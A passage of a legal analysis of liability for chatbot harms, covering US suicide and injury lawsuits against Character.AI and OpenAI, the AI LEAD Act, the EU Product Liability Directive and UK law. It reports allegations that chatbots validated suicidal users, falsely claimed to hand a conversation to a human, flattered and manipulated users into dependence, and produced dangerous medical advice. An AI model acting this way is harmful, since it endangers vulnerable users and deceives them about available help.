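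The strongest argument for the defence is that liability would also affect other users. FIRE, a free speech group, warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection, litigants could use the unpredictability of lawsuits to make developers remove ideas the litigants dislike. A provider cannot know which of many conversations about suicide will end in a death. If a jury can award millions over one of them, the safest policy is to refuse the subject. Someone grieving for a friend, or writing a novel about a suicide, would then lose a lawful conversation that might have helped.

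One reply is that chatbot output has no human speaker. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that language models generate text by statistical methods, without intending to express anything. It compared this with copyright law, which does not protect material that no human created. It also argued that the court needed evidence about how the system worked before deciding the question.

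Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She said the defendants had listed other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembled them. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it has an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that example than to an algorithm carrying out a human's decision.

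scenarica reports that she found the output lacked the human intent the First Amendment requires. That overstates her ruling, since she left the question open, and Bloomberg Government described it more accurately as a "punt". Her use of Barrett's opinion also has a weakness. Barrett was asking whether a platform's owner had expressed anything, whereas Conway had just allowed the company to rely on the rights of its users. A reader can learn from a text, or be moved by it, whether or not anyone intended its message. AEI called the choice of a speculative opinion by a single justice puzzling, and an appeal court might well have agreed.

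The other reply is that the lawsuit concerns design, so it can succeed even if the output is speech. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's argument that age checks and filters for obscene material would not change how the company offered its alleged speech. She added that if the First Amendment did apply, the court should use intermediate scrutiny, which allows a rule to restrict some speech if it serves an important interest and does not restrict much more than necessary. AEI answers that the case is about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however Garcia frames it.

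Both sides have a point, because some design changes affect the message more than others. Age checks and limits on how long a child can talk to a chatbot apply whatever the chatbot says. A filter depends on the content of the reply. Training a model to agree less with its users affects the message more, since it changes the opinions they receive. The free speech defence should therefore be weakest against a claim over missing age checks and strongest against a claim that the chatbot should have held different views.

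### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They blamed a version of ChatGPT that remembered personal details, imitated empathy and tended to agree with him. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing had ended the conversations. The alleged defect in that part of the case is that the software detected the risk but OpenAI had not connected it to anything that would respond.

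Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reported seven more product liability suits that month. In February 2026 a court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge could handle their shared issues while each family kept its own claim. *Order Re* (2026), an order on the request for coordination, lists *Raine* among the cases. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him.

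OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service and therefore outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article still described this as a central question in the litigation on 1 December, and no ruling on it appears to have come in the second half of 2026. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the families' suits, says the companies deliberately chose designs that put emotional intimacy before safety.

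One of the families suing OpenAI lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, in April 2026. They allege that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and made dark statements to keep him engaged. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that, by his father's count, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This will be a hard case under Conway's distinction, because Stoic views on death are clearly ideas. The family's stronger allegation is that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

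Other claimants say that ChatGPT made them lose touch with reality. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim that the chatbot was defective because it lacked safeguards, which let it drive a man with bipolar disorder further into his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the Soelberg estate's federal case includes claims of negligence and failure to warn. In refusing to pause that case, the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

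The suits over medical advice come closest to *Winter*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. They also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. If a book had printed the same schedule, *Winter* would probably have protected its publisher. The parents can argue that a schedule designed for one patient is more like the output of a technical tool, and so falls under *Winter*'s exception for charts and perhaps software.

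### One reply pleaded two ways

The suit over Zane Shamblin's death shows how much a case can depend on the way a lawyer describes a chatbot's reply. On the morning he died, Shamblin indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. ChatGPT told him to rest easy and said he had done well.

If his parents sued over those words alone, they would be asking a court to hold OpenAI liable for a message that encouraged suicide. OpenAI could answer that the message is expression and therefore not a product, and that the First Amendment protects it. It could add that no employee wrote or approved the message, which would make it hard to prove that the company intended to encourage suicide.

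When plaintiffs plead a design defect, the same message becomes evidence of how the system worked. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist, validate suicidal thinking, and stay engaged with suicidal users when it should have refused or withdrawn. On this account, the defect existed before the conversation began and might have produced different words for another user. Even when the parents claim that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide, they say it did so through the chatbot's design.

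A sceptic would object that "validates suicidal thinking" still describes what the chatbot says. A claim about design is most convincing when the defect would remain even if the reply had been worded differently. A better example is the parents' allegation that ChatGPT said it was handing the conversation to a human when it had no way of doing so. The announcement was a false statement, but the missing connection to a human is a fault in the software.

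### What OpenAI answers on causation, misuse and duty

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed misuse, citing terms that barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

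The earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious difficulty for the family, who must show that the product contributed to the death of someone already at risk. The referrals are of limited help to OpenAI, because they show that its safeguards often worked but also that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Misuse normally defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it. In October 2025, OpenAI itself estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

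According to scenarica, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to one health-related lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT was never designed to replace a healthcare provider and that its terms tell users not to rely on it as their only source of medical guidance. Those terms could defeat a failure-to-warn claim if the user read them. They are a weaker answer to a design claim, because a warning usually doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the manufacturer could have fixed.

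Duty is the main issue when a user attacks somebody else. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled.

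Conway's approach to duty could help the widow, since the Florida rule covers foreseeable risks to other people as well as users. But the rule also requires that the defendant be able to control the risk. A gunman acts away from the chatbot, and hunters and event organisers ask many of the same questions he might ask about weapons or crowded places. The claim will depend largely on whether his messages revealed a plan or only look sinister in hindsight. It would be stronger if he had stated his intention and ChatGPT had kept helping him.

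### Lawsuits by the states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its 83-page complaint, the state argues that ChatGPT is dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for contributing to mass shootings (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars. The state's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

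Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. The main accusation is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, while its own staff were warning about the dangers. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for the app, and say it broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They describe the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion as ways of making people dependent on it. Some also object to the collection of children's data.

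A deception claim avoids much of the argument in the families' cases because it concerns what OpenAI's staff told the public. A court need not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether a chatbot's reply is speech, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. The states must still prove that the company's assurances were specific enough to mislead people, and a general statement that a company cares about safety may be too vague. A win would not automatically help the families, because civil penalties normally go to the state.

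### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products or services by declaring them products. In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act to do this. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. Companies that deploy someone else's system could also be liable in some circumstances, for example if they substantially changed it. The bill would stop developers from using their terms of service to waive these rights, and states could keep stronger laws.

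The main benefit of such a law for the families suing OpenAI would be uniformity. Whether a chatbot is a product currently depends on the state and sometimes on the judge, and the court in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product for some claims but not for others. A claimant would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury. Congress also cannot override the First Amendment by calling a chatbot a product, so if a court decided that a claim punished protected speech, the claim would fail under the new Act just as it would under state law.

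Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so another senator would have to replace him as the bill's lead Democratic sponsor.

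## Product liability for chatbots in the EU and the UK

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, as the AI LEAD Act would do for AI systems in the US. A provider in the EU therefore cannot avoid strict liability by calling its chatbot a service. But the directive does not treat information as a product, and a harmful reply can be seen as either information or a software defect. Great Britain still relies on a 1987 Act written for physical goods, which probably doesn't cover standalone chatbots.

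### Which chatbots the directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product, and recital 13 gives AI systems as an example. Software counts whether people install it or use it over the internet, and whether or not they pay for it. The software behind all four kinds of chatbot service is therefore a product. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds a companion app on that model can be.

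According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that first reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still governs older products. This makes it hard to tell which rules apply to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which has been available for years but whose provider keeps changing the model. A substantially modified product counts as new. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A memory feature that turns a general assistant into a companion might qualify, but an update that shortens its answers would not. A claimant could also argue that each newly released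 model is a separate product.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state. Article 3 bars states from offering more or less protection than the directive, with a few exceptions, so national laws should be similar.

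### Who is liable

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. A provider that puts its brand on another company's model is therefore a manufacturer. The company that trained the model can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. The injured person can recover the full amount from either. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the mother had to allege that Google substantially participated in building its technology into Character.AI. Under the directive, the model's maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished chatbot, for example because the provider instructed the model to stay in character whatever the user said.

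Under Article 13, a company's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. The provider of a defective character library therefore could not reduce what it owes by blaming the user who wrote a cruel character. In the US, that user's contribution may give the provider a Section 230 defence. A court applying Article 13 can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

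### Which harms count

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which recital 21 describes as damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Someone who developed clinical depression after months with a companion chatbot might have a claim, but being upset that an update changed its personality would not be enough. Relatives can claim for their own losses only if national law allows it.

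Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim under the directive. The publisher in the Munich case could not have claimed, because its complaint was about harm to its reputation and because only natural persons can claim. A woman whose photograph a chatbot turned into a sexual image could claim only if the image caused her a recognised psychological injury or another harm listed in the directive.

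### What makes a chatbot defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large can expect, taking into account the product's intended users and foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that it need not plan for 15-year-old users because its terms exclude under-18s.

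Warnings also protect companies less than they did in the American defamation cases. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat box about possible mistakes would not be a complete defence. A company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service either.

The harder problem is deciding how much error makes a chatbot defective. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the usual test does not work well for AI products because they exhibit behaviour, whereas traditional products have a fixed condition. An engineer can find the fault in a kettle by taking it apart, but a chatbot may give one person a sensible answer and the next a dangerous one without anything having broken. The law has no standards for how products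 should behave, as it does for people.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A chatbot provider therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the reply. But the recital doesn't set an acceptable error rate, and the public presumably doesn't expect a chatbot to be right every time. A court could compare the chatbot with its competitors, although the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. The clearest case of a defect would be a serious error that a simple, well-known check would have caught.

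### How the directive eases proof

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but for a chatbot, the company holds most of the relevant evidence. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents from its records. A European family in the Raines' position could ask for records of the messages that the company's software had flagged for self-harm.

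Article 10 adds several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How this might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | A defect | It withholds its tests of replies about self-harm |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | It lacks logs that the law requires |
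| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | It urges self-harm on someone who asked for a recipe |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | An overdose follows a dosing error |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The harm built up over months of conversation |

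The last presumption could matter most in suicide cases. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. But the family would still have to show that a defect was a likely cause of the death. If the person had been suicidal for years, the company could use that history to contest the presumption, much as OpenAI has done in *Raine*.

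A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The defence looks weak for encouragement of self-harm, which is now a well-known risk. A company normally also has a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was software still under its control, so a provider remains liable if it makes its chatbot more dangerous with an update.

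### *Krone* and the exclusion of information

These rules apply only if the harm comes from a product, and recital 13 says that information is not "to be considered a product". Product liability rules should therefore not apply to the content of media files or e-books. Article 4 does not repeat this exclusion, and a recital cannot create a rule by itself, but a judgment of the EU's highest court supports the exclusion.

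On 31 December 2016, a health column in an Austrian newspaper recommended covering sore joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a press release on its ruling, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), that the inaccurate article did not make the newspaper a defective product. Neither the publisher nor the printer was liable without fault.

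The court was applying the 1985 directive, which covers movable things but not services. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered*, a scholarly note on the case, explains that the judges regarded the advice as unrelated to the printed newspaper, which was only its medium. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by English barristers, discusses an earlier case in which a hospital's heated mattress burned a boy during surgery because its temperature control failed. The mattress was a defective product, but the hospital had only used it to provide a service, so the directive did not apply to the hospital.

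A chatbot does not fit easily into either case, because it gives advice in words, like the newspaper column, but is also a product whose own operation can go wrong, like the mattress. *Product Liability for Information products?*, another commentary, accepts the result in *Krone* but not all of the court's arguments. The contrast between advice and its physical medium has become less useful now that intangible software is also a product.

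### Whether a harmful reply is information or a malfunction

A provider would argue that its reply hurts people in the same way as the column did, because someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. The software has not malfunctioned, since it produced fluent text as its makers intended. EU legislators wrote the new directive after *Krone*, and recital 4 refers to reflecting the court's recent case law, so they probably meant to keep that result. The provider could add that an e-book containing the same wrong dose would be exempt, and that a reader poisoned by following the chatbot seems no more deserving of compensation than one poisoned by following the e-book.

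The claimant could answer that a chatbot's function is to compose replies, whereas a newspaper remains the same object whatever its columnist writes. Under Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", and a reply exists only because the software ran. Some other products covered by the directive also do harm through information. Under Recital 33, a smoke alarm that fails to warn people may be defective, even though an alarm only gives a signal that people must act on. Recital 17 treats traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a component of that product. These examples are hard to reconcile with a rule that anything a person reads or hears falls outside the directive.

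A claimant might also make the weaker argument that including AI systems in the directive would be pointless if their output didn't count, but many AI systems control cars or machines and can injure people without producing text or speech. The directive's treatment of digital manufacturing files also favours the provider. Recital 16 includes files that control a tool such as a 3D printer but excludes digital files in general, which suggests that legislators distinguished information that controls a machine from information that only informs a person.

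American courts face a similar problem. They ask whether an AI system's informational output functions like a tangible product, according to an abstract by Mark Geistfeld of New York University in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). Geistfeld objects that neither courts nor scholars have explained why tangibility should matter to the choice between negligence and strict liability. The same objection applies to *Krone*, where the court relied heavily on the difference between paper and advice.

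Two examples of wrong medical advice illustrate the two readings. In the first, a chatbot with a search function accurately repeats a wrong dose from a hospital's leaflet. *Krone* seems to apply, because the error existed before the software ran and would be just as dangerous in print. In the second, a parent gives a chatbot their child's weight and the correct dose per kilogram, and the chatbot misplaces the decimal point. A dosing calculator that made this mistake would be defective, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should be treated differently because it answers in a sentence.

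The most difficult example is a chatbot that invents the horseradish advice, including the wrong number of hours. The words could be identical to those in the newspaper. A court would call the advice information if it looked at how it reached the reader, but a malfunction if it looked at the source of the error, because the software produced the figure rather than a columnist. The second approach seems better, since it gives effect to recital 32 without making companies strictly liable for every mistake of someone else's that they pass on. But it would require evidence about the source of each error, which may be impossible to find when a model answers from its training.

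As in the American cases, a claimant can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing that the chatbot lacked a safeguard, such as suggesting emergency help to someone who describes an overdose. No court can have settled these questions under the new directive yet, because it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

If a court classifies a reply as information, the injured person cannot rely on strict liability or on the new Product Liability Directive's help with proof, and will usually have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault claims easier. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) describes the proposal's rebuttable presumption of causality, which would have helped claimants connect a company's conduct with the harm. The Commission withdrew the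 proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely.

### The law in Great Britain

Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 put the EU's 1985 directive into British law and stayed in force after Brexit. It imposes strict liability for defective products, which it defines as "any goods or electricity", without mentioning software. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. (The Law Commission is the official body that recommends law reform for England and Wales.)

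CMS's *UKJT consultation* discusses a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that explains how English law applies to new technology. CMS concludes that the Act doesn't cover pure software, including chatbots based on language models, unless a company builds it into a tangible product. On that reading, a child who heard the same dangerous reply from a talking toy and a phone app could have a strict liability claim only over the toy. A defendant might still use the argument from *Krone* against that claim, although British courts need not follow the judgment because it came after the Brexit transition ended.

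Parliament kept a similar boundary in the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers powers over product safety but defines a product as a "tangible item". Ministers could use those powers to set safety standards for the toy, but probably not for the app. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the Act, which became law on 21 July 2025, did not include proposals to reform strict liability.

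People injured by a standalone chatbot must therefore generally rely on negligence or another existing claim. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's final view that an organisation cannot automatically avoid responsibility for false information from its chatbot. The organisation may be responsible if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf or adopts what the chatbot says. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* adds that developers could be liable if they created a "source of danger", but that evidence and causation will be central to disputes. The parent in the dosing example may have a claim, but would have no presumption to help prove it.

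The Taskforce thinks existing English law can resolve most disputes over AI liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took a much less favourable view of the law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that gaps would leave some people without redress. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and called on the government to legislate. The two views are partly compatible, because a judge may be able to find a rule for nearly every dispute while many injured people cannot afford to prove their case.

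### What the Law Commission proposes

The Law Commission's consultation on product liability runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission provisionally proposes to define products to include software and AI systems, however companies deliver them, and "design components and features of social media and other online platforms". This definition is more explicit than the EU directive's. It could suit a claim about a built-in chatbot or a character library's missing age check, because the claimant could identify the feature itself as the product.

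The Commission also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm and a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties". That test may be harder to satisfy than the "excessive difficulties" test in the EU directive. None of the Commission's main proposals settles whether a chatbot's reply is information, so courts might still face the question raised by the horseradish case even under a new British Act.

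The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Northern Ireland is on a different timetable because some EU product rules still apply there after Brexit. CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland will adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026. A person injured by a new chatbot may therefore have a strict liability claim in Belfast but not in Glasgow.

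## Where companion chatbots and general assistants fall through

Whether a person harmed by a chatbot has any protection depends on the kind of service and the country. The table compares the four services under the main UK, EU and US rules. An empty cell means the rule does not apply. "Unsettled" means the answer depends on a reading that no court has confirmed.

| Rule | Model-only chatbot | Searching assistant | Character library | Built-in chatbot |
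|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK illegal content duties | | Search results; unsettled for the written answer | Published characters; unsettled for private replies | Replies that members post; unsettled for replies the chatbot posts |
| UK strict product liability | | | | |
| EU systemic-risk duties | | If designated; unsettled for replies written without a search | If designated | If the network is designated |
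| EU strict product liability | Unsettled for harm done by words | Unsettled for harm done by words | Unsettled for harm done by words | Unsettled for harm done by words |
| US federal duty to assess risks | | | | |
| US negligence and product claims | Possible; unsettled whether it is a product | Possible; Section 230 may protect text copied from web pages | Possible; Section 230 protects most text that users wrote | Possible; Section 230 protects most posts by members |

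The UK's illegal content duties do not apply to a chatbot that only generates answers from its model, because it has no search or sharing features. The systemic-risk duties in the EU's Digital Services Act do not apply either, because the chatbot is neither a platform nor a search engine. Even if it had 100 million European users, its provider would not have to assess under that Act whether the chatbot made people dependent on it.

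The row for UK strict liability is empty because the 1987 Act probably excludes software without a physical product. The US federal row is empty because Section 230 imposes no duties and Congress has not passed a law requiring providers to assess the risks of their chatbots.

Some of the filled cells offer companion users little. The condition "if designated" excludes most companion apps because they are too small. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Novi, the company behind Joi.com, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025. Even if all of them had lived in the EU, Novi would have had about a seventh of the users needed for designation. Ofcom is investigating the company's age checks, not how attached users become to its characters.

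### Harm without an unlawful message

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man every evening that it missed him, agrees that his friends are unkind, and asks him to stay a little longer. None of these messages is illegal, and a friend might say any of them. After six months he may have stopped seeing anyone else, but a moderator who checked the messages one at a time would find nothing to remove.

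The harm in this example is dependence. A related harm is manipulation, in which the system uses someone's feelings to change what they do, for instance by acting hurt when they try to leave. A chatbot can also gradually encourage a dangerous belief by agreeing with a slightly stronger version of it each time. Laws about illegal content fit all three badly because the harm comes from the pattern of messages.

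*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online safety group Children of the Digital Age, gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. Even if the replies contain nothing prohibited, the child may stop talking to those friends. The article discusses Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a paper on AI companions that considers risks beyond individual harmful messages.

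The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested how ten AI systems, three of them dedicated companions, respond as a conversation develops. According to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers held 180 conversations and examined 1,800 replies to prompts involving antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high risk. Among those systems, companions did worse than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The replies more often supported conspiracy theories than called for violence.

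If each reply independently had a one-in-thirty chance of being high-risk, more than a quarter of ten-reply conversations would include at least one high-risk reply. The real figure could be higher or lower because the risk changed during the conversation. The tests stopped at ten prompts, so they can't show what happens over months, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves instead of observing ordinary users.

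Other research suggests that even short conversations can affect behaviour. Children of the Digital Age also describes *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments where 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers then recorded real decisions, such as whether participants signed a petition. Persuading someone to sign a petition is lawful and usually harmless, but a companion chatbot talks to a person for far longer and has much more information about them.

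### How many people use chatbots for company

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. It found that 81 percent of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those, 53 percent had used one for schoolwork and 9 percent for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35 percent of the children who used chatbots did so every day, and that 64 percent of adults had used one. It gives the age range for the 81 percent figure as 11 to 17, but the headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) fits 8 to 17 better.

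Nine percent of users is about 7 percent of all online children in the survey. The UK has roughly eight million children of that age, so more than half a million may have used a chatbot for company. The survey doesn't show that any came to harm. Some may have enjoyed a fictional conversation without becoming attached to anyone in it. Others who asked for advice about a friendship may not have counted that as company.

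The figure also does not correspond to a type of service, because a child can open a general assistant for homework and end up discussing why a friend has stopped speaking to them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Its report *Talking to machines* (2026) examines whether children use general assistants for personal purposes more often associated with companions, such as social contact and advice on sensitive subjects.

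Dedicated companion services also have a large audience. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that they receive between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK. The average session worldwide lasts only 3.5 minutes, which hardly suggests widespread dependence, though an average can hide a small group who talk for hours and would most need a safety law's protection. The study also found that people spend less time per session on romantic and sexual sites, and return to them less, than on companion services that combine romance with coaching and personal support. Rules aimed mainly at sexual content could therefore miss the services where people spend the most time.

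### Whether the UK's duty of care could cover gradual harm

The Online Safety Act already defines harm to include cumulative harm, so Ofcom might be able to deal with some of these problems if the Act covered more chatbots. Evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 gives some reason to doubt that Ofcom would. The four witnesses, Lorna Woods, Sir Jeremy Wright, Damian Collins and Baroness Kidron, all helped shape the Act. The chair opened by citing an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect.

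Woods said Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the legislation mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. She had expected the regulator to go further without explicit instructions. Wright thought the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take, though he added that a lack of progress might mean harms are multiplying as fast as companies deal with them.

If Woods is right, a general duty to consider cumulative harm may not achieve much for companion chatbots. Ofcom would probably ask providers for a complaints system and age checks, unless Parliament expressly told it to consider dependence. Section 216A would not help, because it covers only illegal content and priority offences. Woods nevertheless opposed replacing the Act, partly because companies would have less reason to comply with a law that was about to be replaced, and partly because enforcement had only just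 begun.

Collins disagreed with Ofcom about whether platforms must search for illegal material before anyone complains. He told the peers that Ofcom had denied any such obligation in its written evidence, but that section 10 requires companies to prevent people from encountering illegal material. His reading would make more difference on a social network than in a companion app. Software that scans private chats for illegal messages would not flag the lonely man's conversation, because every message in it is lawful.

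### Restricting children's access in the UK

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law at the end of April, gave ministers another power that does not depend on illegality by adding section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) explains that ministers can require providers of specified internet services to prevent or restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features. The purpose must be to protect children from a risk of harm, whether or not the harm results from content.

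This suits companion chatbots much better than section 216A does. Ministers could limit how long a child talks to one each day, or bar access late at night. They could presumably also restrict a single feature, such as romantic role-play or a memory of earlier conversations. Nobody would have to decide whether the replies were user content. The same rule could also cover a general assistant that had the restricted feature.

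Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) presents the power as a partial answer to dangerous but legal chatbot content. Its example, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, is poor because encouraging suicide is a crime and the Crime and Policing Act contains offences of encouraging serious self-harm. But the firm is right that illegal content rules leave a gap, as the examples of dependence and manipulation show.

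Section 214A restricts nothing until ministers make regulations under it. They had three months after the Act became law to publish a progress statement, and must normally lay the first regulations within a year of that statement. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and then have another six months. Winston Taylor calculates that the latest date is 21 months after the Act, which would be early 2028. The regulations will also define which ages count as a child for this purpose. A separate section lets ministers choose an age from 13 to 16 at which children can consent to online services using their personal data. Stephenson Harwood notes that ministers could set a different age for chatbots.

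The power does not affect adults. For children, it controls whether they can use a chatbot more than how the chatbot behaves, so if the age limit were 16, a 17-year-old might get the same companion as before.

Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that on 8 September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced further measures against nude images, including a commitment to legislation that would require major technology companies to build protections for children into devices. The government also wants to require apps that children use to stop them from seeing or sharing nudity. Apple and Google had offered changes after three months of talks, but Nandy said these did not match the scale of the problem. Protection on the device could block a nude picture whichever chatbot made it, including a model-only chatbot outside the Online Safety Act, but it would not affect what a companion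 chatbot writes.

### Disclosure and manipulation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems as such, so it can cover all four kinds of chatbot. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must disclose this by the first interaction but does not have to repeat the disclosure, even if the conversation continues for months.

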